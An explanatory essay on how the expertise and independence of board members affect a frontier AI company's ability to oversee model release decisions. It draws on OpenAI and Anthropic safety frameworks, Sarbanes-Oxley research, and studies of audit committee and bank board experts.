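# Expertise and Independence on Boards That Oversee AI Safety

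## What a board does and what safety oversight requires

A board of directors is the small group that holds final legal authority over a company. It meets several times a year, appoints the chief executive and approves the largest decisions, while managers run everything else. At a frontier AI company, one that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models, those decisions can include whether a new model is safe enough to release. How well a board judges this depends a good deal on its members, particularly how many understand the technology and how many owe something to the managers they oversee.

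Anthropic and OpenAI are both Delaware corporations, and Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors* requires a corporation's affairs to be managed "by or under the direction of" its board. Shareholders do not run the business. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* explains that directors owe the company and its shareholders duties of loyalty and care, and that courts defer to directors' business decisions when they meet those duties. Both companies are also public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. A board that holds back a product in good faith therefore faces little legal risk.

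Shareholders normally elect directors for one-year terms (Delaware Court of Chancery, *Roven v. Cotter*), unless the company staggers the terms so that only part of the board is elected each year. Holders of a majority of the votes can usually remove a director at any time without giving a reason, but on a staggered board they generally need a cause, such as misconduct. Companies can write other arrangements into their charters, as Anthropic and OpenAI have. A trust can appoint a majority of Anthropic's directors, and a nonprofit foundation appoints all the directors of OpenAI's commercial company.

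Boards do much of their work in committees. Section 141 lets a board delegate almost all of its authority to them, according to Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 141*, a teaching guide to the statute. Most listed companies have an audit committee to oversee the accounts and the outside auditor, a second committee to nominate directors, and a third to set executives' pay, but a committee on risk or safety is optional.

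An inside director, or executive director, is also one of the company's managers; the chief executive usually holds such a seat. An outside director does not work for the company. An independent director is an outside director who also passes a legal or stock-exchange test of having no material tie to it, so a chief executive who retired last year is an outside director but not an independent one. Nasdaq's rule, reproduced in Securities Law Blog's *Nasdaq Board Independence Standards* (2019), excludes anyone with a relationship that "would interfere with the exercise of independent judgment", and the company's own board decides whether a relationship does. Both Nasdaq and the New York Stock Exchange require a majority of the board to be independent, according to Weil's *Requirements for Public Company Boards* (2026). The general test does not cover knowledge, so a retired diplomat who has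 never seen a model evaluation can pass it, while a leading machine-learning researcher who consults for the company may fail.

### How a release decision reaches the board

A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and which safeguards each level of capability requires. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the frameworks of the twelve companies that had published one by then. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows the usual sequence.

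OpenAI staff first run automated tests on the model. They use a version that almost never refuses a dangerous request and give it the best available tools, to learn what a determined attacker could get out of it. The results go into a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of OpenAI leaders, reads the report and decides whether the model has crossed a threshold in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. In biology, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, and the "Critical" threshold if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and during development if the model is Critical.

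When a model exceeds a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report that covers how severe harm could occur, the safeguards against each possibility, how well those safeguards work and what risk remains. The panel can then recommend release, ask for more evidence or propose stronger safeguards. Its recommendation goes to the chief executive or a designee, who makes the final decision and may also decide without the panel.

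By this point management has made a safety claim, a statement backed by tests and argument that a model is safe enough to train, use internally or release. The fullest version is a safety case, a format from older safety-critical industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes a standard definition of it as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. For AI models, Stelling and colleagues note, a safety case usually argues that the model lacks the dangerous capability, that safeguards would prevent harm even if it had the capability, or that the model is unlikely to attempt harm. Under its later *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, OpenAI also records why it finds the remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that justification.

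The board gets involved late, if at all. At OpenAI, a board committee can demand reports and review the decision, and the board can reverse it. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer approve a Risk Report and any release plans that follow from it, then promptly inform the board and the trust. The board and the trust must themselves approve only when a major role in the case is played by "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the danger that other developers' models already pose. Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months, not with each release. Across the twelve frameworks, Stelling and colleagues found a board-level role in overseeing risk at only three companies, and one of those, Anthropic, had no designated risk committee. They graded documents, so a company may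 do more or less in practice than it has written down.

A board that takes up the question of release can approve it, refuse it, limit it to a small group of users, ask for further tests or an outside review, or insist on stronger safeguards. The board's power to replace the chief executive backs up these decisions, though using it is the most disruptive option.

### Three tasks

A board that oversees AI safety has to judge management's safety claims, resist pressure to accept them without scrutiny, and keep its authority if rejecting them causes a crisis.

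Judging the claim is hard even for specialists. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better tools and techniques may later reveal more. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that confidently ruling out one of its thresholds for automated AI research was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". Methods from aviation and nuclear power carry over only in part, because they rely on stable designs, clear system boundaries and known ways of failing. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes modern AI systems as lacking all three. A director therefore cannot simply check the claim against a settled standard and has to know what to ask, such as how hard the testers tried or whether the model could tell it was being tested.

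Directors who see the danger must still refuse people they work with, even though refusing will reduce revenue and may weaken the company's market position. Some of the pressure to approve a launch comes from arguments that sound reasonable. For example, OpenAI's framework allows weaker safeguards if a rival has released a comparably dangerous model without similar safeguards, provided that the change does not meaningfully raise overall risk, that OpenAI discloses it, and that its safeguards remain more protective than the rival's. Directors have to judge whether this reasoning is sound in a given case or an excuse, and much of what they know about rivals will come from the people who want to launch.

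A board can have clear authority to make a decision and still see it reversed within days. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on November 17, 2023. Four days later, after a staff revolt and pressure from investors, Altman was back and most of the directors responsible were on their way out. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, notes that an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to worries about safety, so the episode did not test whether a board could block a decision on safety grounds.

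### The chance that an unsafe release stops

Suppose management proposes to release a model that is in fact unsafe. For the board to stop it, four things have to happen in turn: the evidence reaches the board, the board understands it, the board votes to stop, and the decision holds. If each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having happened, the overall chance is their product:

P(stopped) = P(reaches) × P(understands | reaches) × P(votes to stop | understands) × P(holds | votes to stop)

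Nobody has measured these quantities at an AI company. The values below are illustrative.

| Board | Reaches | Understands | Votes to stop | Holds | Unsafe release stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few experts | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.19 |
| More experts | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.52 |
| More experts, weak authority | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.17 |

A product of probabilities cannot exceed its smallest factor, so the first board would stop only three in ten unsafe releases even if it were perfect at everything except understanding. Better understanding raises the probability of stopping an unsafe release from 0.19 to 0.52, while perfect delivery of evidence would raise it only to about 0.22. But if the board's decisions then hold only three times in ten, the expert board does slightly worse than the first board did.

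Changing a company's directors can also affect several of these factors at once, so adding more experts or more independent directors is not an answer by itself. An engineer from the industry may improve the board's understanding but make a vote to stop less likely if that engineer's career depends on the chief executive's goodwill. Removing managers from the board may make such a vote more likely but reduce the evidence the board receives.

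A board could be more protective than the arithmetic suggests. It might stop a release it does not understand, out of caution or on the word of an adviser it trusts, and managers might drop a risky plan because they expect the board to refuse it.

### Stopping a safe release

A board could block nearly every unsafe model by voting against all models, so delaying a safe model has to count as an error too. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), a paper on tests in which people attack a model to make it misbehave, gives a rule for weighing the two errors. Let L be the harm from releasing an unsafe model divided by the harm from an unnecessary delay. The company should release the model only if the odds that it is unsafe are no higher than 1/L. If L is 100, the limit is odds of 1 to 100, or a probability of about 1%.

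If the odds start even, the tests have to shift them a hundredfold. The number of failure-free tests this takes depends on how often an unsafe model would do harm. The paper's figures are at least 915 tests if the rate is one in a hundred, 9,204 if it is one in a thousand, and 92,097 if it is one in ten thousand. Existing practice comfortably manages the first number but not the last. A director can learn a good deal about frequent failures from a thousand tests that found nothing, but almost nothing about rare ones.

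Expertise helps directors estimate the odds, but it helps much less in setting L, which depends on whose losses count and how heavily. A director with a fortune in company stock may set L lower than a member of the public would. Delay can also harm safety as well as business. Anthropic argues in its policy that if careful developers pause while others press on, those with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful ones lose their ability to do safety research. The argument is convenient for a company that wants to release, but it isn't obviously wrong. Within the company, each stop that later looks needless probably makes the next one harder to sustain.

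### How researchers study boards

There is little evidence from AI companies about which boards work, because the companies are few, their boards are young, and outsiders rarely see the deliberations. The evidence has to come mostly from older industries, and Stelling and colleagues give some reason to think it can apply to AI companies. They scored the companies' frameworks in four areas and found the widest gap between typical and best practice in risk governance, where the median company scored 20% and one that matched its best peer on every point would score 75%. One possible interpretation, which they offer tentatively, is that AI companies have not adopted methods that already exist in banking, nuclear power and aviation.

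A typical study counts the independent or expert directors on the boards of many listed companies and looks for a statistical link with an outcome such as profit. These links are hard to interpret because companies choose their boards. A firm in difficulty may recruit independent directors to reassure its investors, and the data will then show independent directors alongside poor results that they did not cause. A chief executive with a long run of success may gain more say over who joins, which makes friendly boards look good. Economists call this problem endogeneity. *The Role of Boards of Directors in Corporate Governance* (Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach, 2008), a survey of the field, suggests reading many board studies as "joint statements" about how companies select directors and what effect those directors have.

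Natural experiments, in which an outside event changes some boards and leaves others alone, get around part of the problem. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed a run of accounting scandals, American stock exchanges began to require that a majority of a company's directors be independent. Many companies already met this requirement, so researchers could compare the firms that had to change with the firms that did not, before and after the rule. The comparison is fair only if the two groups would otherwise have followed parallel trends, and the Act brought other reforms at the same time. Even a clean result describes directors whom a rule forced on a company, and they may behave differently from directors the company wanted.

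The outcomes are an even weaker point, because they are only proxies for safety. Restatements, in which a company corrects financial statements it has already published, are a closer proxy than profit because they show that the board missed a false statement. But auditors can check accounts against detailed rules, and restatements are common enough to count. Neither is true of catastrophic harm from an AI model. Judged by profit, a company that releases an unsafe model and suffers no consequences will even look better run, for at least a few years, than a rival whose board held back.

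## Independent majorities after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

When the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, eleven of its fourteen directors were independent, as Tung (2011) notes in *The Puzzle of Independent Directors*. Congress and the stock exchanges nevertheless responded to Enron and the scandals that followed by requiring more independent directors and defining independence more strictly. The new rules gave researchers their best natural experiment so far on how independent directors affect a company.

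### What the rules required

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act dealt mainly with the audit committee. Section 301 of the Act's official text, the U.S. Congress' *Public Law 107–204* (2002), bars exchanges from listing a company unless every member of its audit committee is an independent director. A member may not accept any consulting, advisory or other fee from the company beyond pay as a director, or be an "affiliated person" of the company or its subsidiaries.

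The Act also gave the committee new powers. The committee appoints, pays and oversees the outside auditor and settles disagreements between the auditor and management. It must set up a way for employees to raise accounting concerns anonymously. It can hire its own lawyers and other advisers, and the company must pay them what the committee thinks appropriate. These powers let outside directors get information without going through the chief executive.

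The New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq extended the requirement from the committee to the whole board, a majority of which now had to be independent. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the American market regulator, approved their rules in November 2003, and its order in the Federal Register (2003) sets out the tests. Under the New York exchange's rules, the board had to find that a director had "no material relationship" with the company, and some ties ruled a person out automatically. These were having worked for the company within the past three years, having received more than $100,000 a year from it in pay unrelated to board service, or being an executive of another firm whose business with the company exceeded $1 million or 2% of that firm's revenue, whichever was greater. Nasdaq set its limit on personal payments at $60,000.

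Nasdaq did not count payments that came solely from investments in the company's securities, so a director could own a lot of stock and still pass this test. The exchanges wanted to protect shareholders, so they had little reason to object to a director who gained when the share price rose.

Most companies had to comply by their first annual meeting after January 15, 2004, or by October 31 of that year at the latest. Both exchanges also required outside directors to meet regularly without managers present. The New York exchange exempted companies from the independent-majority rule if one person, group or firm held more than half the votes, and gave newly listed companies a year to meet it.

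### How boards changed

Independent directors had been gaining board seats for decades. Gordon (2008) found that their share at large American companies rose from about 20% in 1950 to 75% in 2005. The new rules pushed companies with fewer independent directors to add more. Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2007), in a draft of *When Are Outside Directors Effective?*, found independent majorities at about 76% of their sampled companies in 2000 and 94% in 2005. The average share of independent directors barely moved between 1996 and 2000, then rose from 61% to 71% by 2005.

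Some of this change may have happened only on paper. *Were Non-Independent Boards Really Captured Before Sarbanes-Oxley?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) explains that the new definitions allowed certain companies to comply by reclassifying existing directors as independent.

Researchers disagree about whether companies mostly added outsiders or replaced insiders with them. The difference matters because a board loses a manager's knowledge only when an insider leaves. Linck, Netter and Yang (2008), in *The Effects and Unintended Consequences of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act*, studied more than eight thousand companies and found that boards grew, which suggests that companies added outsiders more often than they removed insiders. In Duchin and colleagues' sample, the average board shrank slightly, from 9.5 members to 9.2.

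Directors' work became heavier and riskier. Linck and colleagues found that audit committees met more than twice as often after the Act as before. Median pay per director rose by more than half between 2001 and 2004, while chief executives' pay rose by 24%. In a small group of companies that disclosed the figure, the median premium for insuring directors and officers against lawsuits rose by more than 150%. Boards had fewer sitting executives and more retired executives, lawyers, academics and financial specialists. A rule that requires independence thus affects who is willing and able to serve, as well as how directors behave. An AI company that wants independent directors with current technical knowledge has even fewer candidates to choose from, since many of the people with that knowledge work for the company or one of its rivals.

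### No effect on average

Lawmakers had little evidence that these reforms would make companies perform better. Bhagat and Black (1998), in *The Non-Correlation between Board Independence and Long-Term Firm Performance*, had already studied a large sample of American companies and found that those with more independent boards did no better in the long run. They said this challenged the conventional wisdom that boards should consist almost entirely of independent directors.

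In 2005, the legal scholar Roberta Romano reviewed the research and attacked the Act mainly because neither independent boards nor fully independent audit committees had been shown to improve performance. She argued that Congress had legislated in haste and adopted "recycled ideas" that governance reformers had promoted for years. Her criticism is a fair description of what studies had found by then, but it is weaker as an argument that independence does nothing, because endogeneity could hide any benefits.

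The forced changes let researchers avoid that difficulty, but the average result was still disappointing. In *Corporate Governance Responses to Director Rule Changes*, Kay and Vojtech (2015) used data that covered more small companies than earlier work had. They compared companies that had to make at least two of four changes (an independent majority and independent audit, nominating and pay committees) with companies that had to make fewer. The first group did not outperform the second, nor did it cut chief executives' pay or replace chief executives more quickly.

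Debt at those companies did rise by about one percentage point relative to the comparison group, and their chief executives' ownership stakes fell by 0.7 points. Kay and Vojtech attribute these changes to companies adjusting their other controls on managers when a law fixes one of them. If they are right, an AI company required to have an independent board might cut back on another safeguard, and an observer who looked only at the board would miss it.

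### Where outsiders help and where they hurt

An average effect of zero can also result from large effects in opposite directions. In a short model in their draft, Duchin and colleagues proposed that outside directors improve some companies and damage others, depending on information cost, meaning how hard it is for an outside director to learn what managers already know.

Let C be the information cost. V_IN(C) is the value of the company when insiders control the board, and V_OUT(C) is its value when outsiders do. Both fall as C rises, but V_OUT falls faster because an outsider-controlled board depends more on what outsiders can find out. The gain from outsider control is the difference:

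Δ(C) = V_OUT(C) − V_IN(C)

When C is low, Δ is positive because outsiders understand the business well enough and are less inclined than managers to approve things that benefit managers at the company's expense. As C rises, Δ shrinks, reaching zero at a threshold C*. Above C*, Δ is negative because the mistakes of ill-informed outsiders harm the company more than insiders' self-interest would.

If every company already had the best board for its circumstances, a law that changed boards could only do harm. Duchin and colleagues therefore assume that the chief executive chooses the board and receives a private benefit, α, from keeping insiders in control. The chief executive accepts an outsider majority only when Δ(C) exceeds α, so outsiders take control only at companies whose information cost is below C_α, a threshold lower than C*. Companies with information costs between C_α and C* have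 insider boards, although outsiders would serve them better.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Δ(C) = 12 − 3C and α = 6. Then C* is 4 and C_α is 2. At a company where C is 3, an outsider board would add 3 to the company's value, but the chief executive keeps the insiders because he or she would lose a private benefit of 6. A law requiring an outsider board would produce that gain. At a company where C is 6, the same law would reduce the company's value by 6. A researcher who pooled many companies of both kinds could easily find no effect.

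### The natural experiment

To test the idea, Duchin and colleagues identified the 36% of companies in their sample that lacked a fully independent audit committee in 2000, two years before the Act required one. By 2005, the share of independent directors had risen about 11 percentage points more at these companies than at the others. The researchers then predicted each company's board change from whether it had such a committee in 2000 and a few basic characteristics, and compared the predicted change with the company's performance over the same five years. This deals with endogeneity only if lacking the committee in 2000 was related to a company's later performance only through the change in its board.

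They measured information cost with the earnings forecasts of stock analysts. A company scored as cheap to understand if many analysts followed it, if their forecasts agreed with one another, and if the forecasts turned out to be accurate. The researchers combined the three measures into an index and estimated an equation of this form:

change in performance = β × (change in independent share) + γ × (change in independent share) × C + other factors

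The effect of independent directors is then β + γC, so a negative γ means that the effect falls as information becomes harder to obtain. For return on assets (profit as a share of total assets), the draft reports β = 0.629 and γ = −0.340, with C measured on an index from 1 to 3. The effect is positive at 1, zero at about 1.85, and negative at 3. For the other two performance measures, the effect is zero at roughly 1.8 and 2.1. The estimated C* is therefore near the middle of the scale, which would explain why the average effect is so close to zero.

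Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas kept this conclusion in their published paper, *When are outside directors effective?* (2010). Tung reports their main figures, which compare the quarter of companies with the lowest information costs to the quarter with the highest. Tobin's Q is the market value of a company's assets divided by what it would cost to replace them.

| Change that went with a 10% increase in independent directors | Lowest information cost | Highest information cost |
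|---|---|---|
| Return on assets | +1.3% | −1.7% |
| Tobin's Q | +8.1% | −15.8% |
| Annual stock return | +3.8% | −2.4% |

The direction of these effects is more trustworthy than their size. In the 2007 draft, a one-standard-deviation increase in outsiders was associated with a return on assets 0.022 lower where information was hard to get and 0.016 higher where it was easy to get. For a 10% increase, however, the draft's estimates were more than twice the published ones, at 3.9 points lower and 2.9 points higher. The draft also estimated that switching from insider to outsider control raised return on assets by about 12 points where information was easy to get. That is hard to believe, because the typical company in the sample earned about 15 points, so a new board majority would have nearly doubled its profitability.

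The draft's main equation also lacks a separate term for information cost, so if hard-to-understand companies did badly for reasons unrelated to their boards, their poor performance could look like an effect of their outside directors. This is a real possibility because the years covered include the collapse of technology shares. The published study partly addresses the problem by controlling for industry and company size.

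Tung raises a doubt about the index. A director can demand internal documents and question managers, while an analyst mostly has to work from what the company publishes. A company that analysts find hard to understand may still be clear enough to its board. Managers can also influence the score, because they decide how much guidance to give analysts.

### Whether companies can become easier to oversee

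Companies appear to consider information cost when they choose directors. Coles, Daniel and Naveen studied this in 2008, paying particular attention to research-intensive companies, where employees hold much of the important knowledge. Puthenpurackal and Upadhyay write that this team and two others found a larger share of inside directors at companies that are costly for outsiders to monitor.

This pattern does not settle whether an AI company, which is highly research-intensive, should also have more insiders on its board. In the model of Duchin and colleagues, a chief executive who wants a friendly board will also choose more insiders as information cost rises, because doing so then has less of a downside. Good and self-serving choices therefore produce the same correlation. The differences are also small. In the published study, the companies with the highest information costs had only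 2.7% fewer independent directors than those with the lowest.

Armstrong, Core and Guay (2012), in *When Do Independent Directors Improve Firms’ Information Environments?*, argue that directors can change a company's information cost, which the discussion so far has treated as fixed. An independent director who cannot follow the business has a reason to demand better information, and managers who need to recruit independent directors have a reason to supply it.

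Armstrong and colleagues tested this on 1,892 companies, about 30% of which did not yet have an independent majority when the exchanges began to require one. At those companies, the average proportion of independent directors rose by 43%. The researchers then looked at the gap between the prices at which traders will buy and sell a company's shares. Part of this gap protects traders against dealing with someone who knows more, and that part generally shrank after the forced increase in independence. Managers also published more frequent and more precise earnings forecasts.

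The improvement in transparency depended partly on how secure the managers were. Managers' forecasts became less frequent and less precise at firms where managers owned a lot of stock, or where many of the independent directors had joined under the current chief executive. Insiders who expect closer monitoring can respond by withholding information. Where a firm's information was hard to process, the improvement was clearly weaker on only two of the eight measures of transparency.

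Both sets of findings can be true. In the draft by Duchin and colleagues, fewer than 2% of companies moved between the low-cost and high-cost groups from 2000 to 2005. Independent directors may make a company somewhat more transparent without making a very opaque one nearly as transparent as a simple one. Armstrong and colleagues also measured mostly what investors could see. A company can publish better earnings forecasts without its board learning anything new about its laboratories.

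Their result still weakens the case for filling the board of a hard-to-understand company with insiders. If C can fall, a board with an outsider majority might do badly in its first year but well in its third, provided that the directors insist on better information and managers cannot easily refuse. The risk is greatest during the transition, particularly at a company that releases several major models a year.

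### A frontier AI company on the scale

An index built from earnings forecasts would misrank some AI developers. Dozens of analysts follow Google's parent company, so it would probably count as easy to understand. But those analysts try to predict profit, which they could do very well without knowing whether the next model gives a novice meaningful help in making a biological weapon. A developer with no listed shares may have no score. How hard it is for a director to get information depends on what the director needs to know, and a company that is transparent about its revenue can still disclose little about its models.

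Most outside directors are likely to find it hard to inform themselves about the safety of a particular release. The evidence concerns a system that nobody outside the company has studied for long, and directors have no settled standard for judging it. A board of generalists would know much less than the chief executive even if both received the same test reports on the same day.

Managers share part of this difficulty, however. Duchin and colleagues distinguish information asymmetry, where insiders know more than outsiders, from uncertainty, where nobody knows. Their theory concerns information asymmetry. Anthropic's admission that it could no longer easily rule out one of its own capability thresholds is an example of uncertainty. Directors have less reason to defer to a manager's years inside the company when the company's own scientists cannot answer the question. An outside director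 only needs to recognize that the answer is missing, which is easier than supplying it.

A result about profit may not carry over to safety, where V stands for how well the board's decisions protect the public. Managers who gain pay, status or share value from a launch will tend to approve too many launches, and much of the resulting harm would fall on people outside the company, which lowers V_IN. In the invented example above, if insider control does 6 worse by this standard than by profit, the gain from outsiders becomes Δ(C) = 18 − 3C and the threshold C* rises from 4 to 6. At a company where C is 5, an outsider majority would then improve safety but reduce profit, so it would look like a failure in studies of profit.

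The shift depends on outside directors caring more about the public's safety than managers do. The 2003 rules do not ensure this, because they test a director's ties to the company and its managers. An investor's representative may qualify as independent yet want faster releases than the chief executive does, and some of the people most worried about safety at an AI company may be researchers it employs. In such cases, replacing insiders with formally independent directors could move the threshold the other way and make the board both less informed and less cautious.

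The mechanism does carry over. Independence leaves a director free to refuse, but the director can use that freedom well only if the company is easy enough to understand. One obvious way to make it easier is to appoint people who already know the subject. Duchin and colleagues checked whether directors' expertise affected performance and, according to Tung, found no statistically significant effect. But they recorded whether directors had financial expertise, held academic posts, or worked as executives or consultants elsewhere. Very few people who qualify on those grounds could tell a thorough evaluation of a dangerous model from a superficial one.

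## Expert directors on audit committees and bank boards

Duchin and colleagues looked for an effect of expertise on profit, which depends on almost everything a company does. Experts are more likely to make a visible difference on a narrow task that matches what they know. Overseeing a company's accounts is such a task, and research on audit committees suggests that accountants are good at it. Bank directors have the harder job of judging whether the bank is taking too much risk, and the evidence on whether financial experts do this well is conflicting. Judging whether an AI model is safe is more like the bank director's job.

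### Accounting experts and restated accounts

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act directed the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to make companies disclose whether their audit committee included a financial expert. The SEC's (2003) rule requires a company to name at least one such expert or explain why it has none. The board decides who qualifies. An expert must understand accounting principles and financial statements, and be able to assess how those principles apply to estimates and reserves. The expert must also have experience with accounts roughly as complex as the company's own, and understand internal financial controls and the work of an audit committee. A single person must have all of these attributes.

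The SEC had first proposed a narrower definition that required experience preparing or auditing comparable accounts. Companies objected that too few people would qualify. In insurance, for example, many people who knew the industry's special accounting had ties to a competitor. In response, the SEC dropped the requirement for industry-specific knowledge. It also admitted people who had analyzed accounts or actively supervised those who prepared them, reasoning that investment bankers and financial analysts tend to read accounts with "a healthy dose of skepticism". To avoid deterring candidates, the SEC specified in the rule that the named expert carries no more legal liability than the other members.

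Some evidence already suggested that accountants help. *Corporate Governance and Accounting Scandals* (Agrawal and Chadha, 2003) matched each of 159 American companies that restated their earnings in 2000 or 2001 with a company of similar market value in the same industry that had not. It counted independent directors as experts if they were certified accountants or chartered financial analysts, or had managed a company's finances, for instance as treasurer. Of the restating companies, 18% had such a director on the board, compared with 44% of the others. For audit committees, the figures were 15% and 33%. The share of independent directors was almost the same in both groups and did not predict restatements.

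After adjusting for company size and past performance, Agrawal and Chadha report that the probability of restating was 0.31 lower with an expert on the board and 0.23 lower with one on the audit committee. They chose a sample in which half the companies had restated, so these figures don't show how much the risk would fall for a typical company. Suppose one company in a pair restated and only one had an expert on its board. If experts made no difference, the chance that the company with the expert was the one that restated would be 0.5. The estimated chance is about 0.19, so the odds of restating were about a quarter as high with an expert. If 4% of companies without an expert had to restate (an invented figure), about 1% of similar companies with an expert would.

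That difference is large, but experts may not have caused all of it. Well-run companies might both attract accountants and keep honest books. Agrawal and Chadha point out that companies with experts had not been more profitable over the previous three years, but managers can be profitable and dishonest at once, so this only partly answers the objection. Experts could also reduce restatements by helping managers hide errors. Agrawal and Chadha think this unlikely because an independent director has little to gain from a cover-up and a reputation to lose. *Consequences of Financial Reporting Failure for Outside Directors* supports the point about reputation. After a company admitted overstating its earnings, its outside directors lost about 25% of their seats on other boards, and members of the audit committee lost more.

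Investors seem to have valued accountants as well. Defond, Hann and Hu (2005), in *Does the Market Value Financial Expertise on Audit Committees*, studied 702 outside directors who joined audit committees before the Act took effect. They measured how each company's share price moved, relative to its expected movement, over the three days around the announcement. Prices rose when the new member was an accounting expert but did not react to other kinds of financial expert. The rise was concentrated at companies that already had fairly strong governance. *Market reaction to voluntary announcements of audit committee appointments* examined 136 appointments between 1990 and 2001 and also found that prices rose when new members had financial expertise. However, share prices show only what investors expected of these directors, and those expectations may have been wrong.

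Studies of the years after the Act are less encouraging. Rich (2009) examined 1,590 appointments to audit committees between 2003 and 2005 and found no overall change in the quality of financial reporting after an accounting expert joined. Szerwo, in *Audit Committee Expertise*, found that accounting experts no longer did better than other financial experts, even when they had been partners in audit firms. The Act changed audit committees and improved reporting practices generally, so an additional accountant may have had less to fix.

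Chief executives may also have found ways around the new rules. They can no longer formally take part in choosing directors, but *CEO power and the strategic selection of accounting financial experts* (Bedford, 2023) reports that powerful ones still influence appointments informally, for example through friends on the nominating committee. It also reports that effective accounting experts were less likely to chair the audit committee at companies with a powerful chief executive. A company can therefore meet a requirement to have an expert by choosing one who is unlikely to challenge the chief executive.

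### What an accountant can check against

When managers tell an audit committee that the company earned $200 million, an accountant on the committee can ask which rule let them count the revenue from a particular contract this year. The rule is in writing, and the managers did not set it. An outside auditor, who reports to the committee, has already examined the books, so the accountant can ask the same question of someone with no stake in the managers' answer.

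If they all miss an error, it still has a fair chance of becoming public. Of the 159 restatements that Agrawal and Chadha studied, regulators initiated 25 and outside auditors initiated 15. In most of the other cases, the company itself initiated the restatement or the initiator was unknown. The restatements showed the size of the error, and share prices fell by an average of 5.6% relative to the market over three days. Directors learn from such episodes which explanations they should not have accepted, and other companies find out who accepted them.

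Measures of risk are harder to check than accounting figures. Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2021) explain in *Why do bank boards have risk committees?* that most accounting figures describe what has happened, while measures of risk are typically forecasts. They usually forecast how widely results could vary, which is harder to verify than a forecast of the average result. Suppose a bank's managers estimate that it will lose more than $50 million on only one day in a hundred. Neither a $60 million loss tomorrow nor a month without a large loss would prove whether they were right. An expert can examine the model and its assumptions, but may have to wait years for results that show whether the estimate was accurate.

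### Experts at American banks

After the 2007–2008 financial crisis, many people blamed bank directors who did not understand what their banks were buying. If these critics were right, banks with more financial experts on their boards should have fared better.

Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2010), in *Do Independence and Financial Expertise of the Board Matter for Risk Taking*, found the opposite. They studied American commercial banks, savings institutions and investment banks with more than $1 billion in assets from 2003 to 2008, covering between 193 and 322 firms each year. They counted an independent director as a financial expert if the director worked for a financial firm, had a finance job at another company, taught finance, accounting, economics or business, or invested professionally. They also counted retired people. Even under this broad definition, experts made up only 22%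 of independent directors in 2003 and 27% in 2008, and more than a fifth of the firms had none. At the start of the financial crisis, two of JPMorgan Chase's twelve independent directors were experts.

Firms with more experts had more volatile share prices before the crisis, especially among the larger half of the sample. Among those larger banks, the ones with more experts also had less capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before creditors do. Shares in firms with more experts did better than others in 2006, then worse in 2007 and 2008. A one-standard-deviation increase in the share of experts was associated with an additional 5% drop in returns during the crisis, when the average firm in the sample lost 40%. Controlling for real estate lending and other exposures removed this link in the full sample but not among the larger banks. The dividing line was only about $3 billion in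 assets, so the larger group includes many regional banks.

Banks with more experts on their boards did not do more real estate lending, so the experts do not seem to have steered their banks toward the loans at the center of the crisis. The clearest link is that banks with more experts held less capital to absorb losses of any kind.

Firms with more independent boards had steadier share prices, a sign of lower risk. They were also more likely to receive money from the government's rescue program, but this is hard to interpret because sound banks might also have wanted the program's cheap funding.

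Minton and colleagues are cautious about cause and effect because they compared different firms with each other. Boards changed too little over the period to compare each firm with its earlier self. A bank that favors risk might recruit experts and also make risky investments, even if the experts did not encourage them. The researchers also cannot rule out that such banks would have done even worse without experts. The published version, *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (Minton, Taillard and Williamson, 2014), keeps the main finding that expertise was weakly linked to better performance before the crisis and strongly linked to worse performance during it.

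### Experts at German and Spanish banks

German banks with more expertise on their boards lost less in the subprime crisis. German companies have a management board, which runs the business, and a supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the management board. Hau and Thum (2009), in *Subprime Crisis and Board (In-)Competence*, collected the biographies of 593 supervisory board members at the 29 largest German banks. They scored each person on 14 yes-or-no criteria covering education, finance and management. The six finance criteria included having worked in a bank, having traded or invested in financial markets, and having done so in the United States or since 1990.

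They then compared the average scores with the losses that 25 of the banks reported from the start of 2007 to September 2008. Banks with higher scores for financial experience had lower losses, while education and management experience were not significantly related to losses. Hau and Thum report that losses relative to the bank's assets were 46% lower with an increase of one standard deviation in financial experience. Because their equation uses the logarithm of losses, the exact reduction is 1 − e^(−1.083 × 0.428), or about 37%. That is still a large effect, though an estimate from 25 banks cannot be very precise.

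Much of the difference was between private and state-owned banks. About 37% of the owners' representatives at private banks had experience of financial markets, compared with 10% at state-owned banks. For experience of American markets, where the bad mortgages came from, it was 21% compared with 3%. State-owned banks often gave board seats to politicians and civil servants, and their losses were about three times as large as those of private banks after adjusting for size.

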